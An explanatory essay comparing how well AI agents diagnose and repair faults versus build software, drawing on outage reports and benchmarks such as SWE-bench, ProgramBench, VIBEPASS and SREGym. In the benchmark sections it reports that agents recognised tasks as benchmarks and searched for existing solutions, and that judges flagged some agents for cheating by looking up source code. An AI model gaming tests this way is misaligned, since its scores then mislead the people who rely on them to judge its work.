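# Why diagnosis and repair are harder for AI agents than construction

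## Building, diagnosing and repairing: the terms and the claim

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. Programmers use agents to write software, and companies that run large online services now also use them to find out why something has stopped working and get it working again. This is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that SRE takes different capabilities from coding. A stronger claim is that diagnosis and repair are harder for agents than construction, which means making something new to match a description. Testing that claim requires precise terms, because people use "fixing" for several things that can happen separately.

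Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model outputs a request for an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This repeats until the model meets a stopping condition. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents, which choose the order of their own steps, from workflows, where code written in advance fixes that order.

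Agents use this same loop for both building and repair. An agent writing a program runs the tests and reads the output, and one responding to an outage queries logs and restarts servers. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an outage-response agent at Google called AI Operator, which has run on thousands of incidents. It acts alone on minor incidents and needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. So if repair is harder, the reason should lie mostly in the task.

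### From fault to failure

Engineers have settled terms for how systems go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a worn part. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. An error may never lead to a failure, because the system may overwrite the bad value or a spare component may keep it from reaching users.

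An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025 shows the full sequence of fault, error and failure. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault was a race condition, a defect that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. Several copies of a program maintained the network address records for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services rely. One copy, running unusually slowly, wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, cleaning up after its own update, deleted the old set as out of date. The resulting empty address record was the error. The failure followed immediately, at 11:48 PM Pacific time, when customers and other AWS services could no longer open connections to the database in the affected region.

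The failure spread because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, used DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. When EC2 could not reach the database, it gradually lost track of those machines and could not start new servers.

People investigating an outage start at the end of this chain and reason backwards. They start from symptoms, the observable signs of a fault, such as an alert, a log line or a customer's complaint. How far back they go is partly a matter of judgment, which is why the definition includes the word "adjudged". One engineer could blame the empty record, while another could blame the race condition or the safety check, which each copy made only once, at the start of its work, and which was out of date by the time it mattered. Identifying the empty record is enough to restore the database, but preventing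 the next outage requires identifying one of the other two causes.

### Diagnosis, mitigation and repair

Diagnosis means finding which fault explains the symptoms. Mitigation means restoring service, whether or not the fault goes away. Repair means removing the fault. In the simplest case they happen in that order, but each can happen without the others.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system, AI Alert, that only diagnoses problems. It intercepts an alert, spends about two minutes searching monitoring data, recent changes and similar past incidents, and attaches its findings and possible causes for the engineer on duty. It has read-only access, so it cannot repair the service even when its diagnosis is correct.

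Responders routinely mitigate an outage without repairing its cause. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, recommends that every service keep a few actions ready that work against many kinds of outage. The most common is a rollback, a return to an earlier recorded version. Responders can use these actions without fully understanding the outage. The bug stays in the source code and will return with the next release unless someone finds it, but customers can use the service in the meantime. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, agents also restored service in 22 to 62 percent of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and the conditions. The responder still needs at least a rough idea of the kind of problem, because, as Mace points out, moving traffic away from one site is useless if a bad release is about to reach the next site as well.

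Repair alone is less obvious because it attracts no attention. For example, a team upgrades a software library on schedule, and the new version happens to lack a bug that no customer had ever triggered. The upgrade removes this dormant fault even though there was no symptom to explain and no service to restore.

The AWS engineers went through these stages hours and days apart. They traced the outage to the address records by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM. The race condition was still there, so AWS switched off the automation that contained it worldwide and promised to fix the defect before switching the automation back on.

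*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (SRE), tells engineers to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the cause, while saving the logs they will need for that search. New engineers often find this unsettling, especially those who come from product development. This is a small piece of evidence, about people rather than AI agents, that the habits of building do not automatically carry over to diagnosis and repair.

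### A failing checkout

A made-up case will help to keep the ideas together. A web shop's checkout starts failing at 14:10. Customers fill their baskets, press the button to pay and get an error page. An agent with access to the shop's servers receives the alert. Before it has looked at anything, the candidate causes are these:

| Candidate cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| A bad deployment (a new version of the shop's software) | 0.5 |
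| A full disk on the database server | 0.2 |
| A network fault between the shop and its database | 0.2 |
| Something not on the list | 0.1 |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order is reasonable. Working systems tend to keep working until something disturbs them, so Google advises checking the most recent changes early. That advice alone doesn't justify a much higher figure for the deployment. In a case from the same chapter, an application suddenly became almost ten times slower on a Saturday, although no changes to the application or to Google's own systems were under way and the latest ones were days old.

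Any of the four could produce the same error page. If the disk is full, the database cannot write the order. If the network fails, the order never reaches the database. A bad deployment might send the order in a form that the database rejects. The last row could cover an expired security certificate, or an unannounced change that a payment company made to its interface at 14:09.

### The claim in four premises

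The claim that this is harder than building a checkout from scratch has four premises, and some could be true even if others are false.

To begin with, *the fault space is open-ended*. The fault space is the set of all faults that could explain the symptoms, and nobody can write it out in full. If the agent clears the deployment, the disk and the network, all of the probability moves to the row about which it has no information. Faults also combine. Google warns that an outage may need several factors together, none of which would have caused it alone, and twenty candidate factors already make 190 pairs. Construction has a description instead. The description says what would count as finished, and usually a great many different programs would satisfy it, any of which will do. The outage at 14:10 has one actual history, and a diagnosis has to find that one. (Descriptions have gaps as well.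 Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets its specification and the specification was inadequate.)

*The prior state is unknown* means that the agent starts work without a full account of the condition of the system, its data and its dependents. Avižienis and colleagues say that a system's total state includes its computation, communications, stored information, the connections between its parts and its physical condition, and only some of this is visible from outside. At 14:10 some orders may be half written. The deployment may also have changed the layout of the database, so that the older version of the shop can no longer read it. A builder, by contrast, starts from an empty directory or from a recorded version of the code that is the same every time anyone opens it. In the AWS outage, the deletion left the address system in an unexpected, inconsistent state that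 stopped every copy of the updating program from applying new plans. The machinery that normally corrected the records could not correct this one, so people had to do it by hand.

Another risk is that *actions on a live system can do harm*. A live system is running and has users, and actions on it take effect at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues contrast it with a development sandbox, which keeps failures contained, and add that an agent's speed lets a mistake spread further and faster than a human operator's. Even a rollback, the standard remedy, may remove a security patch if dozens of other changes have gone out since the bad one. Diagnosis can also do harm. Google notes that switching on detailed logging may make a slow system slower and confuse the investigation. In construction, drafts are disposable, and a bad one wastes the time and computing it took to write.

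AWS's engineers faced this problem. After the database came back, the system that manages EC2's servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, and says its engineers took care not to make things worse. After several attempts at a fix, they limited incoming requests and restarted selected machines. This worked, but the limit also blocked customers, who got error messages for hours afterwards.

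The remaining premise is that *success is harder to check than for a new artifact*. Builders can write tests for a new program, often before it exists. According to Anthropic, a main reason agents do well at coding is that automated tests can verify their code and they can use the results to improve it. Anthropic also wants human reviewers to check that the code suits the wider system, which tests may miss. During an outage, the obvious test can pass while much is still broken. DynamoDB was answering again by 2:40 AM on October 20, but launches of new servers did not return to normal until 10:36 AM, so an agent that checked only the database would have reported success about eight hours early.

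Intermittent faults make it harder to tell whether a repair worked. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the bugs left in large and complex software are elusive, with triggers so rare and intricate that engineers struggle to reproduce them. Suppose the shop's fault strikes at random, once every ten days on average. If a fix does nothing, the next day will still pass without a failure about 90 percent of the time (e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905), and the chance of seeing no failure falls to 5 percent only after about thirty days. Reproducing the failure on purpose would settle the matter much sooner, but Google observes that this may be impossible on a live system, or may cause more downtime than anyone will accept.

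### Two ends of a range

The premises contrast an unexplained outage with a new program in an empty directory, but most work is neither. Programmers seldom start from nothing. More often, they add a feature to something like an online shop that already has customers, a database and ten years of other people's decisions in it. Avižienis and colleagues don't sharply separate building from repair either. They use "maintenance" for repairs and every other modification of a system in use, and they class all of it as a development process.

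The premises can therefore hold one at a time. An agent that changes the layout of a live database to support a new feature is building from a description and has no fault to find, but it may not know what is in the tables and can destroy them. An agent that fixes a reported bug in a private copy of a project has a fault to find, but it starts from a recorded version and can discard every failed attempt. Anthropic classes the second job as coding, and its example of what coding agents can do is solving real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share projects and report bugs. Some of the evidence used to show that agents build well is therefore evidence that they can repair when only part of the difficulty is present.

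The best-known statement of the asymmetry also comes from the middle of the range. According to *Kernighan's lever*, the computer scientist Brian Kernighan wrote in the second edition of *The Elements of Programming Style* that everyone knows "debugging is twice as hard as writing a program in the first place", and asked how anyone who had been as clever as possible in writing a program would ever debug it. The remark shows that programmers held this view decades before there were agents, but it is weak evidence that the view is right, since "twice" is a figure of speech in a warning against overclever code. It also concerns people debugging their own programs, who have two advantages that the agent at 14:10 lacks: they know the design, and they can usually run the program again as often as they like.

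## Do agents score lower on fixing than on building?

The obvious way to check whether agents are worse at repair than at construction is to compare their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each answer. The best model has passed 95 percent of the tasks on the best-known repair benchmark, while none of nine models could completely rebuild even one program on a benchmark of whole programs. At face value, these scores suggest that agents are better at repair, but the two benchmarks differ in much more than the kind of work, and the other differences could account for most of the gap.

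### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would keep the model, the kind of code, the size of the change and the quality of the checks the same.

Keeping the model the same is hard because a score depends on both the model and its harness, the surrounding program that runs its tools. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reports that the harness alone can change a model's score by 10 to 20 points. A score can also be credited to the wrong model. When independent testers ran Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, its safeguards diverted some prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the rate at 100 percent for ProgramBench, the benchmark of whole programs, so a ProgramBench score under Fable 5's name would be a score for Opus 4.8.

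The kind of code matters because models are trained on much more popular open-source software than other code. Size also matters. One typical repair task needs two extra lines in a login function, while the median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines. The checks matter because tests can reject good work over irrelevant details or accept bad work because they cover too little. None of the benchmarks below meets all four conditions, though APEX-SWE and VIBEPASS come fairly close.

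### SWE-bench and its audit

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a user's written report of a problem. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests then grade the change. Some of them fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix, and the rest check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. Most are bug fixes, and some are requests for new behavior.

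The best score on the 500 problems rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026, and by June Fable 5 had reached 95.0 percent. In between, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI staff picked out 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the issue never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails immediately. Other tests covered more than the issue described. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change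 that fixed three.

Flaws like these make repair look harder than it is. OpenAI also found that some of the published fixes were in models' training data, which makes repair look easier. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on later release notes to supply a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not mention.

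About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that passes 95 percent fails only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones, which OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible as written. Good guesses about a project's conventions could explain some of those passes, but given OpenAI's evidence, memory of the published fixes probably explains some too.

Agents can also search for a solution that someone else has already written. On a different benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, the data company Snorkel AI (2026) found signs that the model recognized the task as a benchmark in 49 percent of Fable 5's trials and 16.7 percent of Opus 4.8's. These signs tended to appear alongside searches for an existing solution.

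A successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025), avoids some of these problems. Its tasks are longer, often involve several files, and might take a professional hours or days. Some come from private company code. At its launch in September 2025, every model scored below 45 percent. By the following June, Fable 5 had reached 80.3 percent and Opus 4.8 had reached 69.2 percent, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI found much less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, but its later audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If that estimate holds, Fable 5 scored above the roughly 70 percent it could get by solving every sound task, so its exact score deserves little trust. The rise is still large and hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are poor at fixing bugs in general.

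### Whole programs and large features

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents get a working program and its user documentation, but no source code or internet access, and must write a program that behaves the same way. They may choose any programming language and design. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and FFmpeg, which processes audio and video. Another agent explored each original program beforehand and recorded its responses as the tests used for grading, 248,853 in all.

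In May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test on any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the tasks. These results seem to count against the claim that building is easier than fixing.

Part of the explanation is ProgramBench's strict pass mark. The median task has 770 tests, and an agent fails the task if it fails any one of them. If a program had a 99.9 percent chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all 770 less than half the time (0.999^770 ≈ 0.46). An agent on SWE-bench also has to pass every test, but it starts from code that already passes nearly all of them. ProgramBench is also an unusual example of construction, because its agents don't get a full description of what to build. They have to work out much of the program's behavior by running it and forming hypotheses, which is close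 to what a diagnostician does. They do have the advantage that they can check any behavior against the original program as often as they like, and its output is always correct.

Memory seems to help less here than on SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required agents to use a different language from the original, which makes it harder to recite remembered source code. The two Opus models scored lower, the three GPT models each gained 4.2 percent, and the others barely changed. When the researchers restored internet access to four models, their judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. So agents sometimes look for existing answers when building as well as when repairing.

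Adding a feature to an existing project is more comparable to fixing a bug than writing a whole program is. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) contains 113 such feature tasks in 91 open-source projects. In one, the agent extends a small programming language so that a slice of a list can skip elements. According to the research group Epoch AI, the tasks are new and were never added to the public projects, so models can't have memorized the answers, and the hand-written checks test only what the code does, regardless of how it does it. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the solutions take about 5.5 times as many lines as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

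GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged almost the same score on DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, about 64 percent. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 70 percent of DeepSWE and Opus 4.8 solved 58 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro they solved 58.6 and 69.2 percent. One model did better on the features and the other on the issues, by about 11 points each. Two models are a small sample, and the harnesses may differ, but the comparison supports neither the claim that fixing is harder nor the opposite claim.

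*FeatureBench* (2026) has a design that could separate some of these effects. It gives agents a description of a feature and its required interface, and has them either add the feature to an existing project or write the same functionality from scratch. Comparing the two tasks isolates the effect of working inside other people's code, which repair and most construction both require. A similar experiment could compare fixing with building by planting a bug in a function for one agent and deleting that function for another.

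FrontierCode measures fixing, though people often group it with the building benchmarks because its scores are low. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes its tasks as fixes for real, hard issues in open-source projects. Its standard of acceptance sets it apart. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a project's maintainers would merge the change (accept it into the project). In version 1.1, hidden tests cover part of this, and the maintainers' own criteria cover the rest, including side effects, style and the project's conventions. A change that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero.

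Under this standard, Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent in June 2026 and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent. These scores are 51 and 56 points below their results on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the drop must come from harder issues. The difference between building and fixing cannot explain it, because both benchmarks consist of changes to existing projects. The scores come from an older version of FrontierCode. Its developer, Cognition, now shows version 2.0 on its public leaderboard, and Epoch AI lists the version 2.0 results separately.

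### The same models on both kinds of work

Mercor's APEX-SWE benchmark tests the same models on both kinds of task. Its Integration category covers building and connecting systems, and its Observability category covers diagnosing and debugging them. Up to June 2026, every model Mercor had measured scored lower on Observability, and none had reached 50 percent. Fable 5 then scored higher on Observability (69.7 percent) than on Integration (61.3 percent) (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026).

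The gap between debugging and building may have been small for earlier models. Fable 5's overall score, 65.5 percent, is the plain average of its scores in the two categories. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 percent overall and trailed Fable 5 by 26 points on Observability. If its overall score is also a plain average, it scored about 44 percent on debugging and 47 percent on building. Mercor gives a margin of error of about six points on the overall scores, and the margin for half the tasks would be wider, so neither this three-point gap nor Fable 5's eight-point reversal is convincing alone. The better evidence is that every earlier model scored lower on debugging than on building.

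Mercor attributes the change to how Fable 5 investigates. Opus 4.8 read code one file at a time, whereas Fable 5 made about ten simultaneous tool calls per run to search code, read logs and run tests. It also spent less of its effort searching and more checking its work.

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) came closer still to a controlled comparison, because it had models both write and repair solutions to the same problems. The researchers collected 173 faulty solutions that other models had written for 76 programming contest puzzles. These were nearly right. The median one passed 71 percent of the official tests, and typical faults were a missed edge case or a count that was off by one. A model first had to judge whether the program was faulty. If it thought so, it had to give a valid input that made the program fail, along with the correct output. In a separate exercise, the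 researchers told the model that the program was faulty and asked it to fix the program.

| Model | Solves the puzzle from scratch (%) | Notices the fault (%) | Notices and exposes the fault (%) | Repairs the program, once told it is faulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 80.4 | 48.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 83.2 | 59.5 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
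| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 39.9 | 15.6 | 45.7 |
| Average of all models tested | 63.1 | 71.4 | 49.9 | 58.6 |

The repair average covers 11 of the 12 models. Those 11 solved 60.4 percent of the puzzles from scratch, less than two points above their repair average, and five of them did better at repairing than at writing. Repair should have been easier, because a model could either use the nearly correct program or ignore it and start again, but on average having that program gave no advantage.

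The larger losses came earlier, when the models had to notice and expose the fault. They noticed it 71.4 percent of the time, though this figure doesn't account for false alarms because all the programs were faulty. They both noticed and exposed it only 49.9 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues traced most of the trouble with tests to finding inputs that trigger the fault. Even when the models knew there was a bug, 86.4 percent of their inputs were legal but only 63.8 percent made the program go wrong. Working out the correct output caused far fewer errors. In other words, the models could write tests but often had no accurate idea of what was wrong with the program. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example, since it scored best at solving the puzzles but below average at exposing the faults.

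Bansal and colleagues tested reasoning without an agent's tools, so an agent might do much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro could write a correct solution to most of the puzzles, so with a command line it could run its own program beside the faulty one on thousands of random inputs until the two disagreed. This only works because each puzzle comes with a complete description of the right answer. Engineers investigating an outage have no correct copy of the company's systems to compare with. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and Fable 5's result on APEX-SWE suggests that newer ones have narrowed the gap.

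### What makes a fix easy

SWE-bench tasks have several features that an outage usually lacks, and the most important is probably the issue text. In one issue, the reporter writes that a function for finding roots misses the root zero, gives a call that shows the mistake, and adds that the function never checks for that case. In another, the reporter writes that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Both reporters had already done most of the diagnosis. If the 14:10 alert about the failing checkout had been written this way, it would have included the name of the new release, the fact that it sends delivery dates in a format the database rejects, and an order that fails. The table of candidate causes would have been unnecessary.

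VIBEPASS gives a rough idea of how much even a little of this information helps. When the researchers told the models only that a program was faulty, the share of faults they exposed rose from 49.9 to 61.3 percent, and from 48.0 to 68.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The failure in a typical SWE-bench issue is also reproducible, unlike an intermittent fault on a live system, and the agent works on a frozen copy of the project. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a container with no network access, from which Epoch has deleted the project's later history. SWE-bench therefore barely tests two of the four premises, the unknown prior state and the risk of harm, so high scores on it are not evidence against them.

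Models in VIBEPASS repaired slightly fewer programs when they received a test from the earlier exercise (55.9 percent) than when they received none (58.6 percent), even though a test should help by showing when to stop. They repaired fewer still (51.8 percent) when they first had to write their own. Many of those tests were wrong, which explains some of the drop. But in the cases where both kinds of test were valid, models repaired 57.8 percent with the supplied test, 64.2 percent with their own and 63.9 percent with none. A correct test that the model can't run may just be one more thing to reason about. In SWE-bench, the hidden tests give the task a definite end, but this helps the people scoring it more than the agent.

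Scores drop when agents start from alerts and logs. On ITBench-AA, a benchmark of incident diagnosis, the best model scored 46.7 percent in mid-2026. There is no matching construction score, so this figure can't show whether agents score lower on fixing than on building.

Agents fix bugs about as well as they build features when they have a good description of the fault and a copy of the code to experiment on, so these results don't support the general claim that agents are worse at fixing than at building. They do support a narrower claim, that models up to early 2026 were worse at finding a fault nobody had described than at writing the same kind of code. The evidence for this comes only from contest puzzles and one company's benchmark, and the newest model on that benchmark scores higher on finding faults than on writing code.

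## Open-ended fault spaces

Nobody can list every fault that might have stopped the checkout at 14:10. In the 1980s, AI researchers worked out exactly how to diagnose a machine that comes with a complete list of parts and a correct description of what each part does. For such a machine, finding every possible explanation is a calculation that stays manageable even with a huge number of combinations. But this approach runs into trouble when the real fault isn't on the list.

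### Diagnosis with a complete list of parts

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) begins with a description of a system, a finite list of its parts, and an observation that contradicts what the description predicts for a working system. A conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given the observation. Let SD be the system description, OBS the observation, and AB(c) the statement that part c is abnormal. The parts c₁, …, cₖ form a conflict if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)} is inconsistent.

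A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts that contains at least one part from every conflict. "Minimal" means that removing any part from the set would leave some conflict unexplained. Without that condition, "everything is broken" would be a diagnosis of any failure.

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, work through a small circuit of three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3, so it should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. Someone measures the outputs and finds 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

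M1, M2 and A1 form one conflict. If all three were working, A1 would output 12, so at least one of them is broken.

The other conflict comes from the output that looks right. Suppose M1 and A1 are working. M1 then sends 6 to A1, and since A1 outputs 10, M2 must be sending 4 to both A1 and A2. If M3 and A2 were working too, A2 would add the 4 from M2 to the 6 from M3 and output 10. It outputs 12, so M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be working.

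Four minimal sets hit both conflicts:

| Diagnosis | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| A1 | A1 receives 6 and 6 and outputs 10 |
| M1 | M1 outputs 4 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, so A2 still reaches 12 |
| M2 and A2 | M2 outputs 4, and A2 receives 4 and 6 but outputs 12 |

A fault in M2 alone is not a diagnosis, because it would also have made A2's output wrong. Measuring M1's output would distinguish between the first two rows.

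Before any measurement, each of the five parts could be working or broken, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The two measurements rule out only five. The other 27 each contain at least one of the four diagnoses in the table, so the table summarizes every remaining possibility.

The number of fault combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A machine with 30 parts has 30 single faults, 435 pairs and 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations in all. But this growth is weaker evidence for the premise than it looks. De Kleer and Williams note that relatively few minimal candidates can usually explain the symptoms, and most combinations are also very improbable. If each part independently has a 1 percent chance of being broken, and at least one is broken, the chance that no more than two are broken is nearly 99 percent. An agent could therefore check only the 465 single faults and pairs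 and still cover nearly all cases.

### What the list leaves out

That calculation needs a complete list of parts and faults that strike independently.

Suppose a drop of solder connects one of the wires between M1 and A1 to ground, so that M1's output of 6 (110 in binary) reaches A1 as 4 (100). All five parts work, but the outputs are still 10 and 12, so the method still gives the four diagnoses in the table. All four are wrong, and replacing M1 or A1 would not correct the outputs.

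The method also doesn't reveal when the real fault is missing. Reiter proves that a diagnosis exists whenever the observation is consistent with the system description. If the description covers only how working parts behave, a broken part could do anything, so the method can always attribute the fault to some part. An engineer could add the wires to the list, but a stray connection could still join any two of them. The circuit has ten signals, including its inputs and outputs, which makes 45 pairs.

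de Kleer and Williams state several other assumptions openly. Taking a measurement has no effect on the machine, and no part works only some of the time. When they troubleshoot a circuit, they also assume that its design is correct. Software breaks this last assumption constantly, because a bug is usually a mistake in the design. In the AWS outage of October 2025, every copy of the address-updating program did exactly what its code told it to do. If the code is the description, there is no conflict, and the theory's answer is that nothing is broken. To get a useful answer, somebody would have had to write down what the program was supposed to do when two copies ran at very different speeds, and anyone who had thought of that could have prevented the outage.

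### Familiar and unfamiliar faults in SREGym

SREGym, which Clark and colleagues published in May 2026, tests how agents perform when some faults are unfamiliar. Its 90 problems run on live clusters, which are groups of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts other programs and restarts them when they crash. Each problem sets up an application, such as a social network or a hotel booking site, sends it simulated user traffic, and injects one or more faults. The agent can read logs, performance figures and records of individual requests, and it can run commands that change the cluster.

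The agent first submits a written diagnosis and then tries to restore service. A language model grades the diagnosis against the injected fault by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and what it affects. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. The model's grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Other programs grade the mitigation by checking the live system.

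SREGym has 47 basic faults and 139 services to put them in, which make 3,623 valid pairs. Its 90 problems use only 2.5 percent of those pairs. Two faults at once would give roughly 6.6 million combinations. As with the 30 parts, though, the total overstates the difficulty, because 3,475 of the pairs are the same 25 Kubernetes faults repeated across the 139 services. Only nine pairs involve a fault in a machine or its operating system.

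Clark and colleagues tested four pairings of agent and model three times on each problem. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while Stratus is an agent for SRE work. They then repeated the tests with disturbances, which are brief, minor events unrelated to the fault, such as a program crashing and restarting. In each cell below, the first figure is without disturbances and the second is with them.

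| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis (%) | Successful mitigation (%) | Both in the same run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 |

Disturbances lowered every pairing's diagnosis score by between 2 and 11 points. Mitigation fell by 17 points for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and changed by less than two points for the others. Clark and colleagues read the agents' steps and found that all the agents were greedy, treating the first plausible anomaly they found as the fault. In one problem, the front end of an online shop had lost a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code looked at the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another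 program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the system that records requests.

Clark and colleagues took 34 of the problems from older benchmarks. Another 43 involve similar faults in other applications and components, and the remaining 13 involve faults or combinations that the older benchmarks do not have. The next table gives the share of runs in which both the diagnosis and the mitigation succeeded, again without and with disturbances.

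| Agent and model | From older benchmarks (34) | Similar faults, new places (43) | Unfamiliar failures (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 / 52.0 | 70.5 / 56.6 | 28.2 / 48.7 |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 45.1 | 58.9 / 44.2 | 17.9 / 10.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8 / 51.0 | 61.2 / 50.4 | 15.4 / 17.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 32.6 / 30.2 | 10.3 / 12.8 |

Moving a known kind of fault to a new place made little difference, and two of the three stronger pairings did slightly better. Scores fell sharply on unfamiliar failures, from 63.7 to 17.9 percent for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. So the number of possible fault locations seems to matter much less than whether the agent thinks of the right kind of fault. Without disturbances, Claude Code's drop was all in diagnosis, which fell to 38.5 percent while mitigation stayed at 74.4 percent.

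The evidence for this drop is thin, however. Three runs on each of 13 problems make only 39 runs, and repeated runs on the same problem are not independent. Claude Code succeeded in 19 of 39 runs with disturbances and 11 of 39 without, so its drop almost disappears when disturbances are added. There is no obvious reason why unrelated disturbances would help, so chance may explain much of the difference. Codex and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 also did better with disturbances, but only by one run each. The 13 problems are also harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, since several combine two faults, one of which produces no symptoms of its own.

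### A bad disk and a retry storm

In one of the unfamiliar problems, a disk intermittently fails to read files, and the databases on that machine crash with an "input/output error". Clark and colleagues ran this problem nine times without disturbances, three times each with Stratus, Claude Code and Codex. No diagnosis scored above 0.22, about two of the nine questions, and none got any credit for identifying the kind of fault. The agents in effect considered only software parts, blaming dropped connections, too much user traffic, or an application that handled the error badly. They never proposed checking the disk, although this is a standard response to such an error and takes a command or two.

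Other unfamiliar problems are metastable failures, in which a temporary event pushes a system into a bad state that keeps itself going after the event has passed. In one example, each request has only 50 milliseconds to connect, and the application can retry it up to 30 times. The application handles 3,000 requests per second until a brief shortage of processor time makes requests time out. One second of traffic can then produce up to 90,000 extra attempts, which keep the system too busy to answer. Those attempts time out as well, so the retries continue after the shortage ends. Timeouts had a similar effect in the AWS outage, where they kept adding work to EC2's queue.

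The faults here are not independent, so the other assumption behind the 99 percent figure does not hold. Each of SREGym's metastable problems pairs a bad application setting with a limit on the application's computing resources. The limit causes no error messages, so an agent finds it only by looking for it. The agents usually found the bad setting, but none identified both faults and how they interacted. In the one run where Codex found the limit, it dismissed the bad setting as a side effect.

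Agents sometimes also invented faults. In one problem, a setting made programs stop to clean up their memory far too often. The agent never looked at that setting. It saw an unexplained gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services, concluded that somebody had added a 150-millisecond network delay in each direction, and tried to remove a network rule that did not exist.

### Newer scores

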